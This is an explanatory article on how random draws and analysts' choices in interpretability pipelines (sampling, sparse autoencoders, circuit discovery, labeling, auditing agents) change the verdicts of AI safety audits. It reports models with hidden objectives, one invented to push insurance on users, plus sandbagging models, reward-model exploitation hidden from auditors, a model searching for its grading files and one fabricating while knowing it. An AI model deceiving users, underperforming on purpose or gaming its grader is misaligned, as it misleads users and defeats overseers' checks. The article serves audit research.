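# How Random Choices in Interpretability Pipelines Affect the Conclusions of AI Safety Audits

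## How interpretability is used in a safety audit, and where chance enters

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. A language model converts each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, at every layer, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. This matters for AI safety because tests of behavior may miss problems. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that safety measures based on behavior can fail against a deceptive model, one that acts as its developers wish while pursuing another aim.

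An interpretability audit checks a model for unsafe properties using evidence from its internal activations or weights (the numbers that training adjusts). It ends in a verdict, such as "a hidden objective was found" or "none was found". Reaching the verdict takes many steps. Some are stochastic choices, which are made by a random draw, so repeating the step can give a different result. Others are analyst's choices, such as where to set a threshold, which a person makes from among defensible options.

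In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release an assistant that helps households with their budgets. An auditor who has the model's weights wants to know whether the model has a hidden objective, meaning an aim that it acquired in training and does not disclose when users ask. The model does have one, which is to steer people toward buying insurance.

### Texts and activations

The auditor cannot run the model on every conversation it might have, so they start with a sample. The company has 10,000 questions from a pilot of the assistant, and a program picks 50 of them at random.

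Some audits use only the opening part, or prefix, of an existing transcript. The auditor can read the model's activations on the prefix or have the model continue it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model continued prefixes. Researchers took transcripts in which the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files the user had not asked it to delete. They cut each transcript just before that point and had the model write new continuations. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program then draws one, so a single prefix can lead to many different continuations.

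While the assistant processes the 50 questions, the auditor records its activations at one layer. Each token yields a vector, here a list of several thousand numbers. The analyst chooses which layer to read. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which provides 56 models with implanted hidden behaviors for testing audit methods, uses layer 50 for one tool and layer 40 for another.

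### Features, circuits and probes

A raw activation vector tells a human reader nothing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In symbols, it approximates an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is one direction in the dictionary, called a feature, each *f* is how strongly that feature is active, and *b* is a constant. For any token, almost all the strengths are zero. The dictionaries in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) had up to 131,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time. In the budgeting assistant, one feature might be active on words about premiums and policies, and another on passages that persuade a reluctant person to do something.

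Training an SAE starts from random weights and runs through the activations in shuffled order. A random seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, determines both the starting weights and the order. Auditors who use a published SAE instead of training their own inherit its seed.

A circuit is a small part of a model's computational graph said to carry out a given task. To find one, researchers change the activation of a single component and measure how much the output changes. A common method is to substitute the component's activation from another prompt, which a program often picks at random. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true. It needs labeled examples, which researchers usually split at random into training and test sets.

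An auditor can also feed a recorded activation to a second language model, which writes a sentence describing the activation's content. The second model samples its answers, as any language model does, and Sheshadri and colleagues query their version five times at each token position. Anthropic warns that these descriptions may include invented details, and places more trust in a concept that recurs across several tokens.

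### Ranking and labeling

The auditor of the budgeting assistant cannot read about all 65,000 features in the SAE, so they add up each feature's activation over the 50 questions and keep the 20 features with the highest totals. Keeping only the k highest-scoring items, such as features, circuit edges or example texts, is called top-k selection. The features in 20th and 21st place may have nearly equal totals, but the auditor reads about only the 20th.

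The 20 features still have no labels. Autointerpretability uses language models to write labels for features and to score those labels. To do this, Paulo and colleagues ran the SAE over a sample of 10 million tokens of text and noted where each feature was active. For each feature, they then showed a language model 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens marked, and asked for a short description of the pattern. To score the description, they gave it to a model along with fresh passages and checked how well the model could tell which ones activated the feature.

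A draw is one random selection of the passages used for labeling or scoring. The analyst chooses the rule for selecting passages, and that choice affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels based on the most strongly activating passages are often concise but do not fit the feature's weaker activations. Labels based on random passages cover more of the range but sometimes fit the strongest cases less well. The text sample also affects labeling. In Paulo and colleagues' largest SAE for one model, 15% of features were never active in the 10 million tokens, so the labeling model had nothing to describe.

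### From labels to a verdict

The 20 labels can be read by a person or by an auditing agent, which is a language-model agent that uses tools to investigate another model and reports a verdict. The agent in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, chats with the target model, and uses whatever extra tool the researchers have given it. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and a separate model judges whether any are right. The agent also samples its text at random, so two runs from the same starting point can pursue different suspicions. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that its investigator agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses, so these differences may persist through the run.

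Suppose in the budgeting case the 14th label is "insurance policies and premiums" and the 19th is "overcoming a customer's hesitation". The auditor finds the pair odd, asks the assistant some questions about savings, sees it repeatedly recommend insurance, and reports a hidden objective. With a different set of 50 questions, the hesitation feature might have ranked 23rd. The auditor would then have seen only the insurance label, which is unremarkable in a budgeting assistant, and might have stopped there. Or the auditor might have asked about savings anyway and reached the same verdict on different evidence.

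*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, gives an example of this kind of judgment. The auditing team did not use SAEs during the exercise, but the researchers tried a published one afterwards, with labels written by a language model. On two of the underperforming models, the most active features had less to do with mathematical and logical reasoning than on the original model. The researchers thought the auditors might have read this as evidence of sandbagging, but disagreed among themselves about whether SAEs would have helped.

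### Published exercises and real audits

The sandbagging study is an example of an auditing game, in which one group builds a model with a known problem and another group tries to find it. A model trained to have a known hidden behavior for testing audit methods is called a model organism. The best-known auditing game appeared in a 2025 paper by Samuel Marks and colleagues, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Four human teams investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, and to hide that it did so. Anthropic later tested its investigator agent on the same game. Some runs succeeded and others failed, and Anthropic found that interpretability tools were among the main factors in the agent's successes.

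*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. After the team trained it not to confess, the rebuilt model almost never admitted its objective under automated questioning. They then tried a small SAE audit, much like the one in the budgeting example, in which they summed each feature's activation over their prompts and inspected the top 20 features. One feature was active where the model acted on a reward-model bias, for example where it added a country's population in parentheses or recommended a film for no reason. In the original Llama model, the same feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry. An auditor who labeled the feature from ordinary text could therefore have called it "chemistry terms" and overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues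 did not know whether finding the feature would have led an audit team to the hidden objective.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from model organisms can depend heavily on how researchers implanted the behavior, and that a tool that is useful on model organisms may not be useful on behaviors that arise on their own.

AI companies also use these tools on models they intend to deploy. In its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried SAE features, explaining models and attribution graphs (a way of tracing circuits). The procedure for Claude Mythos Preview resembles the invented audit on a larger scale. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. It periodically sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which a feature's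 highest activation reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. In one transcript, a feature labeled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for the files that determined its grade.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a different method. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts, using a model that puts activations into words, and looked for places where the internal evidence differed from what the audited model had written. Claude grouped the findings and people reviewed the groups. One group covered cases in which the audited model made something up and, according to the decoded activations, internally represented it as made up. The *System Card* concludes that none of the patterns indicated "significant misalignment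 concerns".

### The stochastic choices

Most of the steps above involve at least one random draw. The table lists these draws and the effect of fixing the random seed for each. "Hides" means reruns give the same result, although a different, equally good seed could have given another.

| Stochastic choice | What chance settles | Stage | Effect of fixing the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sampling | Which prompts or transcripts the audit covers | Choosing texts | Hides the variation |
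| Prefixes | Which transcripts to cut and, if a program decides, where | Choosing texts | Hides the variation |
| Resampled continuations | What the model writes after a prefix | Testing behavior | Hides it; more continuations per prefix shrink it |
| Initialization and data order | An SAE's or probe's starting weights and the order of its training examples | Building the tool | Hides it; a published SAE comes with its seed already chosen |
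| Resampled activations | Which other prompt supplies the substitute activation | Tracing a circuit | Hides it; averaging over many substitutes shrinks it |
| Draws of examples | Which passages the labeling and scoring models see | Labeling | Hides the variation |
| Generated labels | The wording of each label | Labeling | Hides it, if the model's provider allows a fixed seed |
| Top-k cutoffs | Nothing directly; small changes in earlier scores push items in or out of the list | Ranking | No seed of its own; the list holds still only if all earlier steps do |
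| Answers from explaining models | The description of each activation | Reading activations | Hides it; repeated questions expose it |
| The agent's run | Which questions the agent asks and which suspicions it follows | Investigation | Hides it, if every model and tool the agent calls is also fixed |
| Hardware | The order in which a processor adds numbers, and so the rounding | Every stage that runs a network | Neither removes nor hides it |

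Hardware can also introduce chance. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Graphics processors split large sums into parts that may finish in a different order each time. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one is chosen, and the texts from two runs diverge from there. Some software can force a fixed order, though this is usually slower, and a different type of chip may still round differently.

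An auditor can permanently remove variation only by removing the random choice that causes it. Running all 10,000 pilot questions, rather than a random 50, removes the variation due to sampling. Having the labeling model always choose the most likely token removes the randomness in the label's wording, although a slightly different prompt could still produce a different label.

### Repeatable and representative results

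If an auditor fixes the random seed, running the same procedure again gives the same result, so the result is repeatable. But it may not be representative, meaning typical of what the procedure gives across the seeds the auditor could equally well have used.

Suppose the budgeting assistant pushes insurance on 2% of the pilot questions. The chance that 50 random questions include none of these is about 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. An auditor whose seed selects such a set will see no sign of the behavior in those texts, and rerunning the code with the same seed won't change that. A colleague who runs the same code will get the same output and may take it as confirmation, but the second run adds no new evidence because it uses the same 50 questions.

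The same holds for the verdict. Let *p* be the share of all possible seeds with which the audit would report a hidden objective. One run gives a yes or a no, and repeating it with the same seed adds no information about *p*. The share of yeses across *n* independent seeds estimates *p* with a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). Sheshadri and colleagues ran their agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools. If an agent succeeds half the time, 16 runs estimate its success rate on one model with a standard error of 12.5 percentage points.

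Fixing seeds is still useful. It lets another party check that the published code produces the published output, and it lets an auditor comparing two tools give both the same texts. But the auditor needs to choose the seed in advance, because trying several and reporting the most striking run turns a stochastic choice into an analyst's choice without telling the reader. Fixed seeds also help the auditor measure how much one stage contributes to the variation in results under given settings, by repeatedly changing that stage's seed while holding the others constant.

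## Sampling noise, analysts' choices and non-identifiability

Two runs of an audit can disagree for three reasons. The random draws may differ (sampling noise), the analysts may have made different choices, or several incompatible explanations may fit the evidence equally well (non-identifiability). More data reduces sampling noise but does not remove the other two.

### Sampling noise

Suppose the auditor of the budgeting assistant wants to know which of two features is more active. Across everything users might ask, the insurance feature averages 1.0 and the hesitation feature 0.9. The gap varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the average gap over *n* random questions has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. With 50 questions, the standard error is 0.07 and the auditor ranks the features wrongly about 8% of the time. With 200 questions, the error rate falls to about 0.2%.

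Averaging several runs has the same effect, as long as each run uses fresh questions. But if the true gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the auditor would need 100 times as many questions to get the order right just as often.

### Analysts' choices

The auditor ranked features by total activation at one layer. A colleague might rank them by highest activation, or at another layer. More questions would make both rankings more precise, but they could still differ.

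Averaging over choices doesn't solve this, because nobody has said how often an auditor should use layer 40 rather than layer 50. Suppose the auditor tries 12 combinations of settings and the hesitation feature ranks in the top 20 in nine of them. The fraction 9/12 is not a probability, because adding ten minor variants of one method would change it without revealing anything about the model. The auditor could draw at random from a written list of options, but would still have to choose the list and its probabilities.

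*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) distinguishes the two problems in the study of circuits, using "variance" for changes that result from resampling the data and "robustness" for sensitivity to settings and to the type of intervention. The second problem also occurs in neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites a study by Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues in which research groups reached different results from the same brain-imaging data and research question.

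### Non-identifiability

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network receives an input *X*, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the network outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output therefore always equals *X*.

To find the circuit, a researcher switches off every node outside a candidate circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all pass. There are only two possible inputs, so more data cannot help. Preferring smaller circuits rules out {A, B} but does not distinguish {A} from {B}, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged.

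Intervening on A and B separately does settle the question. If the researcher forces A to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit {B} does not include A, so it wrongly predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves {A, B}. Whether an explanation is identifiable therefore depends on both the network and which experiments count as evidence. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

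Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behavior perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average. They also searched the network for places that could implement either of two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

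As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. These networks are far smaller than a language model, whose circuits nobody can enumerate. Méloux and colleagues accept that larger models may not have this problem, but argue that anyone who expects it to disappear needs to show why.

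They also ask whether a unique explanation is necessary. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it supports prediction and control. For an audit, the answer depends on how the explanation will be used. If A and B could each make the assistant try to sell insurance, the circuit {A} would be enough to predict correctly when it recommends a policy. But if an engineer disabled A to remove the behavior, B would keep producing it.

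### Why instability does not prove non-identifiability

In their 2026 circuit study, Méloux and colleagues distinguish non-identifiability from what they call estimator instability. Researchers observe estimator instability when the circuit changes substantially after they perturb the data or the settings. Non-identifiability is a theoretical property, meaning that a unique circuit cannot be recovered even from infinite samples.

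One would expect high instability if a circuit were non-identifiable, but instability does not prove that it is. The changes may come from small samples or a rough approximation, both of which can be improved. For example, the insurance and hesitation features have a definite order, but runs of 50 questions sometimes rank them differently. In the network with nodes A and B, however, a method that estimates each node's importance with some noise and keeps the higher-scoring one will return A in half its runs and B in the other half, however many inputs it uses. With only a few short runs, an auditor could not tell these two cases apart.

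Disagreement due to sampling noise should shrink as the sample size increases. If it doesn't, the candidates may be truly tied, or the gap between them may be too small for the larger sample to detect. Méloux and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with the small language model GPT-2. The overlaps between circuits from resampled data sometimes clustered around several values. Several distinct circuits that fit the data would produce this pattern, but so could a few borderline connections.

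Stability does not prove identifiability either. A program that breaks ties alphabetically will return A every time.

### Measuring disagreement

The Jaccard index compares two sets, such as two top-20 lists:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two lists of 20 features have 15 in common, they contain 25 different features, so the index is 15/25 = 0.6. By chance alone, two lists of 20 drawn from a pool of 100 would share four features on average, which gives an index of about 0.11. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), a study of scores for feature labels, therefore reports lift, the ratio of the index to its chance value. In this example, lift is about 5.4.

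The coefficient of variation (CV) describes how much a number moves between runs, relative to its size:

*CV* = *σ* / |*μ*|

where *σ* is the standard deviation and *μ* the mean. If a feature's total activation is 8, 10 and 12 in three runs, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 2 and the CV is 0.2. The CV becomes misleadingly large when the mean is near zero. The values −1, 1 and 3 have the same standard deviation, but their CV is 2.

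The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how far scores reflect stable differences between items:

*ICC* = *σ*²(between) / (*σ*²(between) + *σ*²(within))

Between-item variance comes from lasting differences between items, and within-item variance comes from changes in one item's score across runs. Van der Ben and colleagues treat 0.75 or more as good, 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and anything lower as poor.

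Suppose a language model scores the labels of four features in three runs:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hesitation | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Savings | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Taxes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Average** | **0.75** | **0.75** | **0.75** |

The average is the same in every run, so the CV of the averages is zero. An auditor who keeps the top two features gets insurance and hesitation from both run 1 and run 2, so the Jaccard index between those runs is 1. But run 3 gives savings and taxes, so its index with run 1 is 0.

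The estimate of the ICC from two runs is (*M* − *W*)/(*M* + *W*), where *M* is twice the variance of the four features' averages and *W* is the variance of a feature's two scores, averaged over the features. For runs 1 and 2, the features average 0.85, 0.85, 0.65 and 0.65, so *M* is 0.0267, *W* is 0.005 and the ICC is 0.68. For runs 1 and 3, *M* is 0.0067, *W* is 0.02 and the ICC is −0.5. This estimate is negative, although a true share of variance cannot be, because each feature's own scores differ more than the features differ from one another.

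This version of the ICC, ICC(1,1), suits repeated random draws. For named conditions, such as two different labeling models, van der Ben and colleagues use ICC(2,1), which accounts for scores being consistently higher under one condition. Both versions also depend on which items are sampled. If all the labels are about equally good, the ICC will be low even when the scores barely change across draws or conditions.

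### SHAP: a unique answer with unstable estimates

SHAP is a method that attributes one prediction to the model's inputs, such as an applicant's income or savings. It is based on the Shapley value from game theory. To credit an input, one measures how much the prediction changes when that input joins a set of inputs that are already known, and takes a weighted average over all such sets. Values for the unknown inputs come from other people's records, called the background data. For a person *x* and a set *S* of known inputs, the value of the set is

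*v*(*S*) = the average of *f*(*x* on *S*, *Z* elsewhere) over background records *Z*

where *f* is the model. Once the model, the person and the background distribution are settled, each input has exactly one Shapley value, so the explanation is identifiable. But with 16 inputs, an exact calculation needs 2¹⁵ = 32,768 sets for each one. SHAP programs usually sample instead.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that rejects a loan application with high confidence. One SHAP run gives the main reasons as credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run on the same model and application gives savings, checking account status and credit history. The two top-three lists have no features in common (a Jaccard index of 0).

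They tested four datasets, from 392 medical records to 45,960 census records, and several types of model. Each explanation used 100 background records, the sample size common in SHAP's official tutorials. They made five runs per prediction, which gives ten pairs to compare, and varied the model's training seed separately from the explainer's. Retraining the model generally caused more disagreement than rerunning the explainer on the smaller datasets, and less on the larger ones. Explanations could be unstable even when the model's prediction was confident.

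The choice of measure affected how serious the problem looked. Hwang and colleagues found that Euclidean distance, which compares the sizes of the attributions, can understate changes in the ranking. Suppose six inputs have attributions of 0.052, 0.051, 0.050, 0.049, 0.048 and 0.047, and a rerun reverses their order. The Euclidean distance between the two explanations is only 0.008, but their top-three lists share no inputs.

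Some of this disagreement is sampling noise. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations became more stable as the background grew from 100 records to 1,000. A larger background takes more computing time, and even with 100 records, one set of 9,000 predictions took them about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. They do not attribute all the variation to the background records, because their seeds did not always control how the program sampled sets of inputs.

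The analyst chooses whose records belong in the background. Using all applicants gives different values of *v*(*S*), and so different exact answers, than using only approved applicants. The analyst can also use K-Means to replace the background records with a few weighted cluster centers. K-Means made runs agree more closely, so an auditor who checked only whether reruns agreed would choose it, even though its explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full training data.

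### Reliability and validity

Van der Ben and colleagues study only reliability, which is whether repeated measurements agree. They call it a precondition for validity, which is whether the measurements measure what the researcher says they do. If a feature's score depends mostly on which passages a program happened to draw, the score cannot be a good measure of the feature. But a reliable result can still be wrong. Ten labeling runs on ordinary text might all have labeled the feature from the replicated auditing game "chemistry terms" and missed its link to the hidden objective.

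*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, 1,000 tests on noise produce about 50 false positives.

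The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem. It cites studies in which probes, SAEs and circuit methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For the paper's own demonstration, the researchers fed 300 film-review sentences to a randomly initialized copy of BERT, an older language model. Some components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

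A correction for multiple tests would probably remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes along information about the words it receives, and a probe can learn from words like "terrible". Repeating the experiment with new random weights could well give a similar accuracy, but a researcher who took this stable result as evidence that the network had learned about sentiment would be wrong.

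### Explanations as statistical estimates

The paper proposes treating an explanation as an estimate. Researchers first state which questions the explanation will be tested on, what kinds of explanation they will consider and how they will score errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. If even the best has a high error, none of the candidates fits. If several tie, as {A} and {B} do, researchers should report all of them. They should also report the uncertainty from limited data.

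They then test the explanation against an alternative hypothesis, for example that a random network would do as well. They apply the same method to *N* randomized copies of the network and compute

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (*N* + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the real network must beat every copy to pass the usual 5% threshold.

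The December 2025 version of the paper applies this test to BERT, using 20 randomized copies. Probes for sentiment beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed only in the middle layers. The sentiment probes' accuracy is therefore not good evidence that BERT represents sentiment, though failing the test does not prove that BERT lacks such a representation.

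The paper acknowledges that beating a random network is a weak test, and also suggests comparisons with shuffled labels, networks with one randomized block and partly trained versions of the model. For the budgeting assistant, a more useful comparison would be an earlier version that did not push insurance, if the company had kept one. If the insurance and hesitation features also ranked in the top 20 for that version, the pair would be weak evidence of a hidden objective.

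Some researchers would rather fix the methods than add statistics. The paper argues that many fixes so far, such as limiting a probe's capacity or adding random baselines, are statistical remedies adopted one at a time. Other researchers judge an explanation by whether it is useful in practice. The paper presents this view sympathetically but notes that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings if it has no baseline or estimate of uncertainty.

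It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Skimming 20 labels for leads is exploratory, but an auditor who reports a hidden objective because of those labels is making a claim and needs to test it.

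## Sampled prompts and prefixes

Researchers use the word "resampling" for three different things they do with the texts they run through a model:

- They redraw the dataset, which means taking a new random set of prompts and repeating the whole analysis.
- They replace one component's activation with the activation it had on another prompt.
- They regenerate text, which means having the model continue the same prefix again.

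Circuit discovery works by replacing activations, and researchers test its stability by resampling the dataset. They regenerate text mainly to study what a model writes, including its reasoning before it answers.

### How researchers find a circuit

A language model's computational graph consists of components, such as attention heads (which move information between tokens), and edges that each carry one component's output to another. GPT-2 small, an early model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 edges.

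One standard task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "Then Anna and Tom went to the market. Tom gave a coin to", the model should continue with "Anna". To find the edges that matter, researchers take these steps:

1. They write a corrupted version of the prompt, in which the second "Tom" becomes an unrelated name such as "Lucy". The text no longer favors Anna over Tom.
2. They run the model on the clean prompt and record how much higher it scores "Anna" than "Tom" as the next word.
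3. They run the clean prompt again, but give one edge the activation it had on the corrupted prompt. The change in the model's preference for "Anna" is that edge's importance score.
4. They do this for every edge on many pairs of prompts, and average each edge's scores.
5. They rank the edges by the size of the average, keep the highest-scoring ones up to a cutoff, and drop any that no longer connect to the rest.

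In symbols, the score of edge *e* on one pair of prompts is

*S*(*e*) = *Y*(clean prompt, *e* from the corrupted prompt) − *Y*(clean prompt)

where *Y* is the preference for "Anna". If swapping one edge's activation lowers *Y* from 3.0 to 2.4, the score is −0.6.

Computing exact scores takes two model runs per edge for each pair of prompts, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 pairs in GPT-2 small. Most studies therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the difference between an edge's two activations by the gradient, which is the rate at which *Y* changes with the activation. EAP scores every edge at once, but it assumes that *Y* changes linearly with the activation. A refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

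The coefficient of variation determines how precise the average is. If an edge's scores have mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the average over *n* independent prompts has a relative error (its standard error divided by its size) of

(*σ*/√*n*) / |*μ*| = *CV*/√*n*

With a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.5, 100 prompts give a relative error of 5%. With a CV of 2, the error is 20%, and the researcher needs 1,600 prompts to reduce it to 5%. Even small errors can matter, because a slight change in an edge's score can move it across the cutoff, which adds it to the circuit or removes it.

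### How much circuits change with the data

In their 2026 circuit study, Méloux and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. Besides IOI, they used subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose a singular or plural verb, and Greater-Than, where it must complete a year so that it is later than one already in the prompt.

They began with exact scores, which were feasible to compute only for GPT-2 small on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half its mean, a CV of about 0.5. An exact score has no estimation error for a given pair of prompts, so the scores vary because the model relies on an edge more for some prompts than for others. With EAP, the CV often exceeded 1. By the formula above, EAP then needs at least four times as many prompts for the same relative error. More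 prompts do not correct any systematic gap between EAP's scores and the exact ones.

The researchers then made 100 bootstrap datasets and found a circuit from each with EAP-IG. They also tried paraphrased prompts and new datasets for the same tasks. The table gives the average Jaccard index between the edges of two circuits.

| Change to the data | Reported mean | Model-task pairs averaged | Mean over the five shared pairs |
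|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 8 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 5 | 0.80 |

The reported means cover different tasks because the researchers considered the subject-verb prompts too simple to paraphrase. The last column uses only the five combinations of model and task that appear in all three tests, and the bootstrap circuits look even less stable there. Subject-verb agreement had raised the bootstrap mean, partly because GPT-2 small's circuit for it had a single edge, which was the same for every bootstrap dataset and so gave a perfect index of 1.

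Many of the other circuits were also tiny. Those for the instruction-tuned Llama model had 3 to 33 edges under the settings tested. If two three-edge circuits share two edges, their Jaccard index is 0.5, so one borderline edge can make a circuit look unstable.

The gap between the bootstrap and new-dataset results is puzzling, because a bootstrap imitates drawing a new dataset of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism stays the same when the prompts change, while individual edges vary with sampling noise. But new datasets contain sampling noise too. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Some other difference between the datasets, such as their size, may explain part of the gap. The bootstrap figure is therefore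 evidence that circuits can be unstable, but not a reliable measure of how much sampling noise alone changes them.

Analysts' choices changed the circuits more. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the researchers compared the circuits from seven combinations of settings with the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on Greater-Than and 0.071 on IOI. The two IOI circuits had nine and six edges, so an overlap of 0.071 means they shared one edge. Both disagreed with the full model on about 70% or more of prompts, so neither was a good explanation of the model.

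A difference in size between two circuits can also produce a low index. For the base Llama model on IOI, one method returned a circuit with 448 edges, while the typical circuit had seven. Their index was 0.016, the value they would have if the larger circuit contained all seven edges.

Varying many settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, and seven appeared in more than 80%. The circuits thus consistently excluded most edges and usually included the same seven, but varied in which of the others they contained.

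Results can be stable even when a circuit's edges are not. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior. It compared two seeds for drawing the example texts on Gemma-2-2B. On a sycophancy task, the circuits' edges had an index of only 0.58. The steering vectors were still nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 (1 means the same direction), and they reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount. Each vector averages over many features, so replacing a few edges changes it little. Two seeds are not many, but the result shows why an auditor should check the quantity that the verdict depends on as well as the list of edges.

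### Reducing the noise in edge scores

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the instability to the way EAP-IG computes its scores. EAP-IG moves the input from corrupted to clean in *K* steps, averages the gradient over all of them, and multiplies by the total change in the edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step. If *a*ₖ is the activation and *g*ₖ the gradient at step *k*, the scores are

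EAP-IG: (*a*_K − *a*₀) × (*g*₀ + *g*₁ + … + *g*_K₋₁)/*K*

CEAP: *g*₀(*a*₁ − *a*₀) + *g*₁(*a*₂ − *a*₁) + … + *g*_K₋₁(*a*_K − *a*_K₋₁)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 2, and stays at 1 in the second, when the gradient is 10. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (2 + 10)/2 = 6. CEAP gives 2 × 1 + 10 × 0 = 2, because the activation did not change in the second step, when the output was most sensitive to it.

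Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. The branch whose replacement changes the output most always gets the largest score. With EAP-IG, another branch can score higher.

The stability test compared circuits found from four subsets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000 per task. It covered two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, another family of language models, and analyzed each sentence template separately. CEAP's circuits overlapped across subsets at least as much as EAP-IG's and reproduced the models' behavior about equally well. Some of the variation under resampling therefore comes from the approximation, and a better approximation reduces that variation without more data.

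They also examined a different kind of variation. A circuit that reproduces a model's behavior well on average can appear to fail badly on individual prompts. The usual measure of failure is

*U* = |1 − *Q*(circuit)/*Q*(model)|

where *Q* is how much the output changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If the full model's change is 0.8 and the circuit's is 0.6, *U* is 0.25. If the changes are 0.01 and 0.06, *U* is 5, although the actual gap is smaller. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values mostly came from prompts on which the full model barely reacted, and they regard this variation as largely benign. An auditor who sees a few very high values should therefore check the denominator before rejecting the circuit.

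### Whether template dependence is noise

The differences between templates remained even with better scores. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts written in different templates. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them.

This seems to conflict with the index of about 0.80 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 version of that study as showing that paraphrases can produce dramatically different circuits, but the averages in the 2026 version do not support this. Two differences in design probably explain most of the conflict. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase prompts for the subject-verb task, where Wu and colleagues report the two separate groups. They also averaged scores over whole datasets, which usually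 mix several templates.

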